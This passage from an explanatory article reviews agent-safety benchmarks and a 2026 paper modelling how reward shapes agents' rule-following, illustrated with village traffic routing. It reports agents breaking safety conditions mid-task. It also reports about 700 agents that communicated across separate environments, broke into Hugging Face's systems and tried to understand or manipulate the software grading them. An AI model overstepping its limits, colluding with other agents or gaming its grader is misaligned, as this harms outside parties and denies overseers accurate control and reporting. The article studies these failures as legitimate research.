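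*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether agents completed their tasks and whether they did so safely. It gave 13 agents, based on models from late 2023 to 2025, a total of 1,312 tasks on websites, phones and simulated robots. The users had no bad intentions and nobody tried to mislead the agents. The best agent, which controlled a robot arm, completed 35.19% of its tasks without a safety violation. GPT-5, planning actions for a household robot, completed the task in 65.84% of its runs. In 40.99% of all its runs, it completed the task but broke a safety condition along the way or at the end.

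In the household tasks, a version of the model Qwen3-VL met 73.95% of the safety conditions that applied at the end of a task, but only 9.09% of those that applied during it. A penalty that compared only the final state with a baseline would have missed most of the violations during the task.

### How close are these tests to a village street?

All three benchmarks use tasks designed to provoke harmful behaviour, so their rates don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour under study. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 helped write the tasks and judge the results, and was also one of the models tested. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* reports that agents such as Claude 4.5 Opus took hundreds of harmful actions after harmless instructions, but the researchers used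 software that searched for instructions likely to cause such actions. Companies have also released newer models since these tests.

Some of the harms are externalities. The child who receives a violent image took no part in the request, and neither did the colleagues who lose a shared cache. Many other harms fall on the user, such as a broken disk or exposed files. Almost all the harms are plainly wrong once someone points them out. A shortcut through a village is harder to judge, because it is a net benefit if each car costs residents 40 cents and a net loss if each costs 1 euro. An agent could do well on all three benchmarks and still be unable to make that trade-off.

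The tests also look at one run at a time. Hu and colleagues do count harm caused by a series of steps that are each harmless alone, and on the tasks with warning signs in the project, they found it in 24.1% of the runs that counted. But each agent worked alone in its own copy of a project. A thousand agents that each send one car down a quiet street would all pass such a test, even though together they would fill the street with traffic.

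*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the tasks. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or manipulating the software that graded them, and that some agents refused or held back. The incident doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way, but it led the three researchers to ask what happens when training rewards only the task.

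### Rewarding conduct as well as the task

Brennan and colleagues model an agent with many identical copies. In each round, a copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear. This represents how developers keep and reuse the versions of an agent that do well.

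Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds and conduct in 20%. A group of copies that always completes the task dies out the first time conduct earns the reward. If a share $f$ of the copies completes the task, the group's long-run growth depends on

$$0.8\log f + 0.2\log(1-f)$$

which is highest at $f = 0.8$. The fastest-growing group therefore takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. If people never reward the task in some situation, the best share there is zero.

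An agent with fixed weights on task and conduct can't achieve this everywhere. If the value of the task affects its choices at all, a valuable enough task will almost always outweigh the rule. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, an assistant with fixed weights holds a document it should never share, but becomes almost certain to share it once the request is urgent enough. Similarly, a router whose score puts a fixed weight on noise will send cars past a bedroom if the queue on the motorway is long enough. That may be right for noise, but not for a rule that people mean to be absolute.

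Their alternative is an agent that learns from what people reward in each kind of situation. After $n$ experiences of a situation, $k$ of which rewarded the task, it completes the task with probability

$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the agent's tendency before it has any experience, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight on an impact penalty. If both are 1 and people have rewarded the conduct 100 times out of 100, the agent breaks the rule with probability 1/102, however urgent the task is. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization.

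Later training can undo an agent's good conduct. Suppose the developer then moves the agent to a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it completed the task. After 100 experiences there, the agent breaks the rule half the time. A single monitored copy is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once after only 12 experiences. With 1,000 earlier lessons in conduct, this number rises only to 37. An agent that gives recent experience more weight can lose its good conduct within seven experiences, however long it spent learning it.

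Small neural networks behaved similarly in experiments by Brennan and colleagues. One that kept training on its whole history broke the rule with a probability of 0.12 after about 21 task-only experiences of each situation. Networks that trained only on the newest experience broke it with a probability above 0.97 after three or four. The researchers tested no language models, but they propose an experiment to find out whether such models behave the same way.

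A developer could make a rule permanent by building in a prohibition that later training can't weaken, but then the agent can't learn that the rule was wrong. If people would reward the forbidden action in 5% of cases, a group of copies with the prohibition would last an average of 20 experiences of the situation. A permanent ban on routing traffic through village streets would have a similar weakness if a landslide closed the motorway.

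Through socialization, an agent learns to avoid a harm that nobody has listed only if someone objects at the time. In a situation it has never met, the agent follows its initial tendency, which with the values above means breaking the rule half the time. It can do better by treating the new situation like a familiar one, but the model doesn't include a way for the agent to learn which situations are alike.

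Brennan and colleagues also stress that the agent learns whatever its environment rewards, which reflects only the judgments of the people who take part. If only drivers rate a routing agent's trips, the agent will leave out residents' preferences, as the score Google learned from drivers' choices does.
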